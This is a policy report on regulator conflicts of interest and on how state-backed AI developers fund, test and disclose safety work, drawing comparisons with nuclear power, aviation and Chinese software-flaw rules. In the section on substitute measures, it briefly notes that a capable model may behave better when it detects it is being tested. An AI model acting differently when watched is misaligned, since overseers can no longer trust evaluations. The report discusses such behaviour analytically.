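In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which continued to build nuclear weapons, to encourage a private nuclear industry and protect the public from radiation. During the 1960s, critics said the commission's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant location were weak.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that the commission's work passed to a research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and to a new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the split. Supporters had good reason to want it, because a regulator that the public distrusts is of little use to an industry that needs permission to build.

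The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the new regulator began work. It is hard to say whether the old commission would have done worse, because serious reactor accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison.

#### The Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also began with both duties. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that critics accused the agency of letting cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary asked Congress to reconsider the FAA's mandate.

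That October, Congress amended the FAA's duty of "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics". It deleted "promoting" and kept the other two verbs, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. It also removed the industry's development from the aims of the agency's regulation of air commerce, leaving safety. The change was smaller than people often suppose, because the head of the FAA must still encourage the development of civil aviation under the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*.

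Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* points out that the FAA still promotes commercial space flight while regulating it, and that it both runs and oversees the air traffic control system. After the dual mandate ended, the agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But American air travel had become much safer during the decades of the dual mandate. Airlines lose passengers when planes crash, so promoting aviation often requires making it safer.

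#### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Parliament set up an independent commission (NAIIC) to investigate. In its 2012 report, the chairman called Fukushima "a profoundly manmade disaster", and the commission blamed the plant's operator, the regulators and the government. Scientific American summarised the finding as long-standing collusion between regulators and industry.

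The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was privately owned at the time. Regulators can therefore fail to control a firm they are supposed to promote even when the state owns none of it.

Japan created an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, the same year the state took a majority stake in TEPCO to keep the company solvent. In 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures, and it kept the ban in place for more than two and a half years. One case proves little, but here state ownership did not prevent a long and expensive penalty.

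A regulator can keep its ties to industry after it is moved out of a ministry. In its statement *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, objects that the authority has taken on staff from the firms it regulates and their subcontractors, including in its licensing departments. The group accepts that these staff are a fairly small share of the authority's 1,064 employees, and that they may not handle matters involving their own company.

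In the United States and Japan, legislators acted after a crash, a meltdown or a loss of public confidence. Their decisions show that they came to see the dual mandate as a problem, but not how much harm it did. No country ended the dual mandate at only some of its plants, so researchers have no controlled comparison to measure that harm.

### Nuclear plants sold to competitive operators

America's nuclear industry provides something close to an experiment on how profit affects safety. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors moved from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

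*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the reactors that remained under price control. Safety appeared to improve at the sold reactors, which had fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure for workers. They also produced more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners were careful because shutdowns had become expensive. If a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a safety problem that closes it for a month costs the owner about $14 million, plus repairs. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown.

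Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement in unplanned emergency shutdowns, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The improvement is therefore in doubt, but neither analysis found that the sales had made the reactors less safe.

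This evidence shows what happens when a company gains more from keeping its plant running. It does not show that private owners are safer than the state, because most of the sellers were already private companies. Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. Limited liability means owners would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, and an owner about to close a plant for good might skip repairs.

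### Public stakes in AI developers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was offering the Trump administration shares while the administration was deciding when the company could release its next model. Business Today's *OpenAI proposes giving Trump Administration a 5% stake* reports that the administration had delayed the global release of GPT-5.6, and that Altman had discussed the stake with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent.

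A 5 per cent stake would give the government little financial reason to spare OpenAI a fine. If it fined the company $1 billion, it would collect the whole sum and lose about $50 million as a shareholder. By contrast, the public pays the whole of any fine on a wholly public water utility.

The government, however, collects nothing when it delays a model. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost each American very little, but their combined loss of about $4.3 billion would make headlines. In *Sam Altman offers a Trojan Horse to American taxpayers*, Mukunda argues that politicians would be under strong pressure to keep the share price up before each election, since any voter could check it on a phone. The Energy Department backed both Solyndra and Tesla, but only Solyndra, which failed, became an election issue.

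Mukunda also suspects that OpenAI wants to become a company the government cannot let fail. It lost about $21 billion from operations in 2025 and had promised to spend $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years. A regulator would then face the problem that Konisky and Teodoro describe with the Navy, because it could not credibly threaten to close the company. The same problem could arise even if the government owned no shares, if the armed forces or public services used OpenAI's models heavily.

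Altman's proposal that other leading developers contribute equal stakes would reduce the government's temptation to favour OpenAI over its competitors. But the government would still profit from the industry as a whole, so it would have a reason to resist any rule that slowed every developer.

In India the conflict could arise within a single ministry. The Indian Express' *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies* describes plans for the state to take 1 to 2 per cent of the developer Sarvam in return for subsidised computing power. The electronics and IT ministry writes India's AI rules and runs the subsidy programme, and government departments buy from the subsidised firms. Any rule that hurt one of Sarvam's competitors could raise the value of the state's shares. EBC's *Telecommunications Carriers* (2020), from a European business lobby, makes a similar complaint about telecommunications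 in Japan, where the government is both regulator and major shareholder, and calls for an independent regulator. The lobby represents competitors, and its concern is fair treatment rather than safety.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours small, non-voting public stakes. To limit the conflict of interest, Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund and bar it from influencing regulators. Japan's treatment of TEPCO suggests that this separation can work. It would work less well in the United States if the fund and the safety regulator both took orders from a president who cared about the share price.

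#### Where the comparison is weak

The American study of public plants is a poor guide to AI developers for two reasons. Public utilities often break rules because they struggle to raise money for equipment, whereas the largest AI developers can raise billions from private investors. The study also counts violations of detailed legal limits, and few such limits exist for AI models. A government that wanted to protect its own developer could leave a rule unwritten or approve a release early, and would rarely need to waive a fine. Researchers would find unwritten rules and early approvals much harder to count than waived fines.

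The Chinese evidence on personal connections may also apply to AI companies in other countries, although it concerns deaths in mines and factories. Former officials advise AI companies in several countries, as Cédric O did at Mistral. The ties are closer in the Gulf, where a national security adviser chairs G42 and a crown prince chairs Humain. A safety official there would be inspecting a company led by one of the country's most powerful people. If Fisman and Wang are right about the effects of connections, such companies will face few inspections until something goes wrong.

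Promotion rules like China's would be difficult to copy for AI. Provinces could set targets for workplace deaths because they are frequent enough to count every year. An AI catastrophe might never happen, or might happen once, so an official could neglect the danger for a whole career and still have a perfect record. Governments could instead judge officials on the tests they carry out and the faults they get developers to fix, but those measures are easier to manipulate than a count of deaths.

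The nuclear sales suggest that competition need not make AI developers careless if a regulator can stop them from selling an unsafe product. In June 2026 the US government showed it could do this by restricting Anthropic's strongest models until the start of July. A developer that expects to lose weeks of revenue to such a restriction has a commercial reason to find dangerous faults first. That reason is weaker if the developer believes a government that owns shares in it will hesitate to halt its sales.

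## How much do state-backed AI industries put into safety?

No leading AI developer appears to publish its annual safety spending, and government budgets cover only part of the work. Based on the available figures, public safety budgets seem tiny compared with public support for the industry, but the figures do not show that developers with more state backing do less for safety.

### What developers report

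Anthropic has disclosed more about its safety effort than most AI companies. In September 2026 it reported that safety took 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one sample week in July. For research driven by AI systems, the share was 12 per cent. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company's draft prospectus, a document for investors ahead of its first public share sale, gives no figure for safety research. In it, Anthropic warns that the returns on safety work are unclear and that this work competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers.

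The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Six per cent of that would be about $540 million, but safety research must have received less, because the total includes the cost of running models for customers. If only a tenth of the total went to research, safety's share would be about $54 million in six months, still five times what Congress gives the main US testing centre in a year. The estimate is rough, because one week may not be typical, it excludes wages, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety.

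Delaying a model may cost more than safety research does. According to the public prospectus, Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The company's revenue was about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, each month of delay would cost about $270 million in sales, though some customers would buy later.

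### What the substitutes measure

Without spending figures, researchers have to rely on indirect measures, all of which can mislead. A count of safety staff, for example, depends on job titles. An engineer who stops a chatbot from insulting customers may work on the safety team at one company and the product team at another.

How much safety research an organization publishes depends on how open it is as well as how much work it does. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, but its staff continued testing, so anyone counting its reports would have wrongly thought the work had collapsed.

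A company can weaken the commitments in its published safety framework and still count as having one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Test results come closer to what matters, but a weak model can pass a test for dangerous skills because it can't do the task. A capable model may behave better when it detects a test, a problem that Anthropic's prospectus also mentions. Budgets of public testing bodies are easier to compare, but they leave out work by intelligence agencies and don't show whether developers must act on the results.

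### Public testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, because it adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to the American figure. Together, the two ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

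| Government | Main public body for AI safety | Its power over developers | Public money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute, $80–90 million a year | None | £2 billion over several years, announced in 2025 |
| US | CAISI, $10 million a year plus a loan | None | $5 billion pledged for AI in government-backed science |
| EU | AI Office, €46.5 million to set up | Can investigate and fine | €20 billion planned for very large AI data centres |
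| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a state research institute | None; the science ministry enforces the law | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) proposed for 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration and several technical bodies | Can block a public release | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in the national AI fund |

The last column mixes different kinds of money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes the US pledge, which pays for science and not for AI companies. The European figure is planned and also depends on private investors, and the Chinese fund will invest over many years. South Korea and China do most of their safety work inside larger organisations, so their spending on it is harder to isolate.

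The contrast between Britain and the United States is large enough to hold despite these problems. If the British money covers four years, the UK spends roughly eight times as much on promoting AI as on its safety institute. The American pledge is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. Even if the government spread the pledge over ten years, the ratio would be 50 to one, without counting the Intel stake or tariff exemptions.

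A safety body's budget is a poor guide to its legal power. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all began without regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office had a modest start-up budget but regulates the whole European market, and since August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The British institute has to persuade developers to let it test their models, though it has had some success. According to Transformer, in reports on their strongest models in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several weaknesses and its American counterpart, CAISI, with none.

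#### The American centre in 2026

CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill before Congress would double it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million a year.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new process for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and has them consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. About a week later, news emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop some of its work.

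Semafor described a halt to work that resembled the new review. The Wall Street Journal's *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried in Hindustan Times, describes a narrower halt, in which CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments while officials carried out the order, but it kept testing models for the government. Some officials were annoyed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

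The publication halt had exceptions. In July CAISI and its British counterpart published an assessment of a Chinese model. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October CAISI also helped write voluntary guidance on accidents during training and testing. A mercantilist government would have good reason to publicise the faults of a rival's products while keeping quiet about those of its own companies. Senator Budd's office (2026) defended CAISI on similar grounds, praising it for steering American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

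OpenAI lobbied to protect CAISI, which does not fit the simplest version of regulatory capture. OpenAI may have seen CAISI, a small civilian body it already knew, as a safer choice than the likely alternative, which was testing by security agencies that might be quicker to delay a release.

CAISI also lost two directors within months. The White House removed one after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, the director's former employer. By October it planned to put three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, under its direction, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of such a move hope for more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften findings to suit the industry. The centre already had little influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's strongest models days before the government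 restricted them in June, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision.

### Safety frameworks and state backing

A frontier safety policy sets out how a developer will test its models for dangerous abilities, what level of ability would cause concern and what the developer will do if a model reaches that level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 or in the following months, 20 companies promised to publish one. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 had done so by December 2025. Some of those 12 have close links to their governments, and some of the eight that had not published a policy have no such links.

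| Developer | Link to a government | Published a policy by December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | State investor; chaired by the national security adviser | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Government research body | No |
| Naver (South Korea) | Private; chosen for public computing support in 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral (France) | Small public stake | No |
| Zhipu (China) | Investment from city governments | No |
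| MiniMax and 01.AI (China) | Mainly private investors | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (US) | No public stake | Yes |
| IBM (US) | No public stake | No |

The two Emirati organisations answer to the same government, but only G42 kept its promise. It needs American chips and has Microsoft as an investor, so it had more reason to reassure foreigners. A policy may also matter more to a company with many customers than to a research institute.

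No Chinese company that signed in Seoul had published a policy, whether or not it had state investors. But in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a detailed framework for Chinese developers. It includes limits for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. If a model crosses one of the framework's "red lines", its development or release can be restricted. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk tests. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without releasing the results.

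Published safety policies are now a weaker sign of goodwill because California's SB 53 has required them from large developers since January 2026. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027.

Independent ratings show a gap between Chinese and American companies, but also a wide gap among the American ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, graded eight developers in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI received a D, the same grade as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Alibaba received a D−. The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly.

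### What the Kimi K3 tests found

Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model much less capable of cyberattacks than the leading American models, but more capable than any earlier open-weight model. It could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a poorly defended company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

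The assessment included only a few tests, all of them on hacking. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. The results therefore compare the models' abilities and don't show whether the American safeguards would have worked better.

It also does not show how much Moonshot spent on safety. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its developer would do more good by testing the model for dangerous skills before release and withholding it if it has them.

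A model that is far behind the frontier needs fewer such tests, but this is becoming a weaker excuse for testing less. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude from the Kimi results that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out whole attacks against weak networks.

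### China's compulsory assessment

Since August 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that this disproves the common American claim that China does not regulate AI, and that an industry can still grow quickly with checks before release.

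A national standard issued in April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, in five groups: harmful content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of individual rights and unreliable service. The standard builds on a 2024 technical document that explains how the tests work. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts a sample of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers at least 90 per cent of the time. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

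Many of these checks protect users, for example from discrimination or misuse of their personal data. Others enforce "core socialist values". The money a developer spends on passing the assessment therefore pays for both safety and censorship, and counting it all as safety spending would make Chinese developers look more careful than they are.

The assessment does not require tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out a serious cyberattack or escape human control. Chinese officials know about these dangers. A non-binding framework from the country's cybersecurity standards committee names them, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two high-risk. Zhang and colleagues want regulators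 to make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory and to require every frontier developer to have a safety policy.

The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China, so a developer does not need the assessment to publish its weights for foreigners or sell them hosted access. This limit is consistent with a mercantilist government, which cares most about harm at home. Mercantilism explains the missing tests less well, because an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack could hurt China too.

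### Control and growth in Beijing

China has tightened and loosened its AI rules at different times. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that the government promotes growth when it feels behind in technology and tightens control when it feels strong.

They divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, officials thought China was catching up, so they invested heavily and regulated little. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Between 2020 and late 2022, a more confident government cracked down on its technology companies. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made China look behind again, and officials loosened restrictions to help its developers catch up. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored their confidence. For the first time since 2017, that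 confidence favoured tighter control while a weak economy gave officials reason to put growth first.

The compulsory assessment fits Singer and Sheehan's theory imperfectly, since it began in 2023, during a period of loosening. The theory can still account for it, because officials softened an earlier draft of the rules before adopting them. But four periods are a small sample, and it is easy to infer a government's mood from the same policies the mood is supposed to explain. Confidence and growth also moved together before 2025, so the earlier periods cannot show which mattered more.

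The period since then is a better test. In 2025 China issued its new testing standard, required labels on AI-generated content and added AI risks to its cybersecurity law. In 2026 the state bought a stake in DeepSeek. This looks like moderate tightening and continued support, as Singer and Sheehan's theory would suggest when the two pressures conflict. The tightening is much milder than the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

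Tighter state control does not necessarily make AI safer. In early 2026, Chinese regulators quickly restricted the AI agent OpenClaw in state-owned companies and government offices because they were worried about data security. If Beijing becomes more confident, it may well demand stricter censorship and data security without requiring tests for catastrophic risks.

### State backing or closeness to the frontier?

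Chinese developers generally have closer ties to the state than American ones, but they also have fewer advanced chips, weaker models and different laws. Any of these could explain why they publish less about catastrophic risks. Comparisons within one country avoid some of these differences, and give little support to the idea that state backing makes developers careless. G42 published a policy when another Emirati state body did not, and the Shanghai laboratory went further than most private Chinese companies.

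Safety work is a heavier burden for developers with less computing power. A thorough set of tests that used $5 million of computing would take 0.1 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $5 billion a year on computing, and 5 per cent for one that spends $100 million. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of training the leading models at least doubles each year. Developers elsewhere will find it increasingly hard to match the leaders' safety research, even if they spend the same share of their budgets on it. But Meta and xAI have very large data centres and still received a D, so a developer that can afford safety work may choose not to do much of it.

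A developer close to the frontier has more reason to test, because its models are the first to acquire dangerous skills. It also has more to lose by being cautious. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it cited the difficulty of acting alone while competitors carried on.

Neither computing power nor closeness to the frontier explains what governments spend. Britain has much less AI computing power than the United States and no British-owned leading developer, yet it spends several times as much on testing. Testing may be easier to support there because Britain has no national champion to protect, or because expertise in testing gives it influence over an industry based elsewhere.

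Closeness to the frontier seems to explain how much a company puts into safety better than state shareholdings do, though the evidence is thin. Chinese models are now catching up, which should make the answer clearer. If closeness to the frontier is the main cause, more Chinese developers, whoever owns them, should start to publish tests for cyber and biological risks. If their models match the American ones and they still test only what the content rules require, government policy will be the better explanation.

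## What do state-backed AI industries disclose, and to whom?

AI developers can disclose information to the state, to customers and rivals, or to the public. The Chinese and US governments can now see some models and test results before anyone else outside the company. The public learns much more about what models can do than about the harm they could cause. State backing may explain some of this secrecy, but private developers in several countries withhold the same information.

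### Why firms should reveal good results, and when they don't

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a firm with a good product will reveal its quality even if no law requires it. Suppose developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Customers can check any score a developer publishes, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect. If every developer stays silent, customers expect 50, so a developer that scored 80 gains by publishing. Once everyone above 50 has published, the silent developers average 25, so one that scored 40 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the worst developers have nothing to gain by publishing.

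The argument fails if publishing takes staff time or creates legal risk. If that burden is equivalent to losing 20 points, developers that score below 40 stay silent, and customers expect a silent developer to score 20. A developer that scores 40 does no better by publishing, because subtracting the burden also leaves it with 20.

Publishing may hurt the best developers most, because rivals have more to learn from them. If imitators take away 60 per cent of the value of any score a developer publishes, a developer with a perfect score of 100 keeps only 40. It would get 50 if no developer published, so nobody publishes.

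Customers also need to know whether the developer ran the test. Suppose half the developers never ran it, and customers can't tell which. A developer that scored badly can then withhold its result and pass for one that never tested, and in the example, developers that scored below about 41 will do so. A law requiring developers to publish any results they have may not solve this problem. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that sellers may respond to such a rule by not testing.

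The theory doesn't fit tests for catastrophic AI risks well. Outsiders can rarely check the results, some details would help attackers, and most customers won't pay extra to protect strangers. A result can also please one audience and alarm another, as when a model's high score on a hacking test attracts security companies but worries the officials who license exports. A state-backed developer has even less reason to publish if its most important customer is a ministry that gets the results privately.

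### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Openness can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, models a race in which each competitor trades off safety against speed, and an unsafe technology may cause a disaster that harms everyone. The paper compares races in which competitors know nobody's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

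Information about a rival has two opposing effects. Competitors that discover they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. If they discover a wide gap, the leader can be careful and the follower has little to gain from taking risks. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, more information simply increased the danger.

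Telling rivals whether they are close or far apart can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how likely they are to be close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 30 per cent when rivals know they are close, 4 per cent when they know they are far apart, and 15 per cent when they don't know either way. If they are equally likely to be close or far apart, telling them raises the average risk from 15 to 17 per cent. If there is only a one in four chance that they are close, telling them lowers it to 10.5 per cent.

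Chinese and American developers are now fairly close in capability, so news of progress may well add to the pressure on them. But a developer can explain how a safeguard failed without revealing when its next model will be ready. A government could therefore reasonably keep some capabilities secret while requiring developers to disclose accidents.

### Accidents and software flaws in other industries

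In the Soviet nuclear industry, information about an accident stayed within one part of the state. In November 1975, fuel ruptured in the first reactor at the Leningrad plant as operators were bringing it back up to power. The accident exposed a weakness in the RBMK design, which could become hard to control at low power with few control rods in the core. Chernobyl had reactors of the same design, but it belonged to the electricity ministry, while Leningrad belonged to the secretive ministry that built nuclear weapons. Nobody told Chernobyl's operators about the accident before April 1986, when one of their own reactors exploded during a test at low power.

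In its 1992 report on Chernobyl, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, criticised the poor exchange of safety information. But better communication might not have prevented the accident. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The designers told other plants about the problem but did not correct it before the accident, apparently because people assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

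Private American companies also failed to pass on a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and the core partly melted. American nuclear utilities then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which circulates lessons from accidents among its members and grades their plants confidentially. The utilities had a strong reason to cooperate because an accident at one plant could close them all.

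Governments' own targets may also distort the information they receive. From 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths in several categories, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017) found far more reported death counts just below the ceilings than just above them. Real improvements in safety would not produce such a sharp break at the limit, so officials had probably manipulated some of the counts. The study does not show how many deaths they hid.

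AI incident reports could suffer from the same problem if officials or developers expect to be punished for each one. To avoid this, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues note that the code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

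#### China's rule on software flaws

Since September 2021, companies that sell software or network equipment in China have had to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also forbids anyone from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software relied on. The engineer followed normal practice and told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, but the company did not promptly tell China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council in 2023 that the industry ministry passes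 reports of flaws to other bodies, including some linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

Chinese law requires companies to report the software flaws they know about to the government, which gives the state a chance to exploit a flaw before foreign users can fix it. A mercantilist government would want that advantage, although the rule also helps China protect its own networks. Other governments keep flaws secret too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used one in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company, but the NSA had found that flaw itself. The EU now has its own 24-hour reporting deadline, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

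### What AI developers tell the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies' openness on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclosed a model's size or the results of risk tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition had stricter criteria and 55 new questions. In October 2026, Exame still reported that edition as the current one (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

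The table gives the scores of ten of the companies. The last two columns show the share of questions about the model itself and about its risks that each company answered adequately.

| Developer | Country | Open weights? | Total score | Model information | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | Yes | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Yes | 66 | 75% | 60% |
| Anthropic | US | No | 46 | 25% | 60% |
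| Google | US | No | 41 | 0% | 20% |
| OpenAI | US | No | 35 | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes | 32 | 75% | 20% |
| Meta | US | Yes | 31 | 75% | 20% |
| Alibaba | China | Yes | 26 | 75% | 0% |
| Mistral | France | No | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | US | No | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages in the last two columns are based on only four and five questions, so a single answer changes them a lot. Still, Meta and DeepSeek both disclose a good deal about their models and little about the risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI do roughly the opposite.

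The nine American companies in the full index averaged 43, and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Most of that gap comes from IBM and Writer, two American companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Without them, the American average is 31. The three highest scorers all sell to businesses, which fits Grossman and Milgrom's theory if business customers ask more questions than consumers do.

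The theory also helps explain which test results companies publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability help to sell a model, while results on risk could help someone sue its developer. Customers have reason to be sceptical even of the good results, because only two companies released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat the ability tests.

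DeepSeek and Alibaba may have scored too low because neither submitted a report, so Wan and colleagues had to search for the information themselves, partly in Chinese. They also had to search for Anthropic's information, and Anthropic still scored above average. State ownership can't explain DeepSeek's score, because no state fund owned any of the company until June 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June, gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the three Chinese companies a D or D−. Mistral and xAI did no better than the Chinese companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. Zhipu, which has city governments among its investors, completed it.

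### What developers tell governments

Governments receive information that these indexes cannot count. The amount that reaches the public varies a great deal from one system to another.

| Arrangement | What the authorities can receive | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| China's filing system | Test questions and results, and details of training data | The service's name and filing number |
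| US review of June 2026 | Early access to a model, if the developer agrees | The rules of the process, but not the tests or threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| EU AI Act and its code | Technical documents, risk reports and incident reports | A summary of the training data |

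#### China's filing system

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had been filed in China by the end of 2025. The total had risen to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is an increase of 497 in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Another 955 applications that use a filed model had completed a simpler local registration.

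These numbers count services, not Chinese models or AI companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

A product must display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so customers can check that the model has been through the filing process, but not how well it did. The regulator sees much more, but little about catastrophic risks, because its assessment does not cover them.

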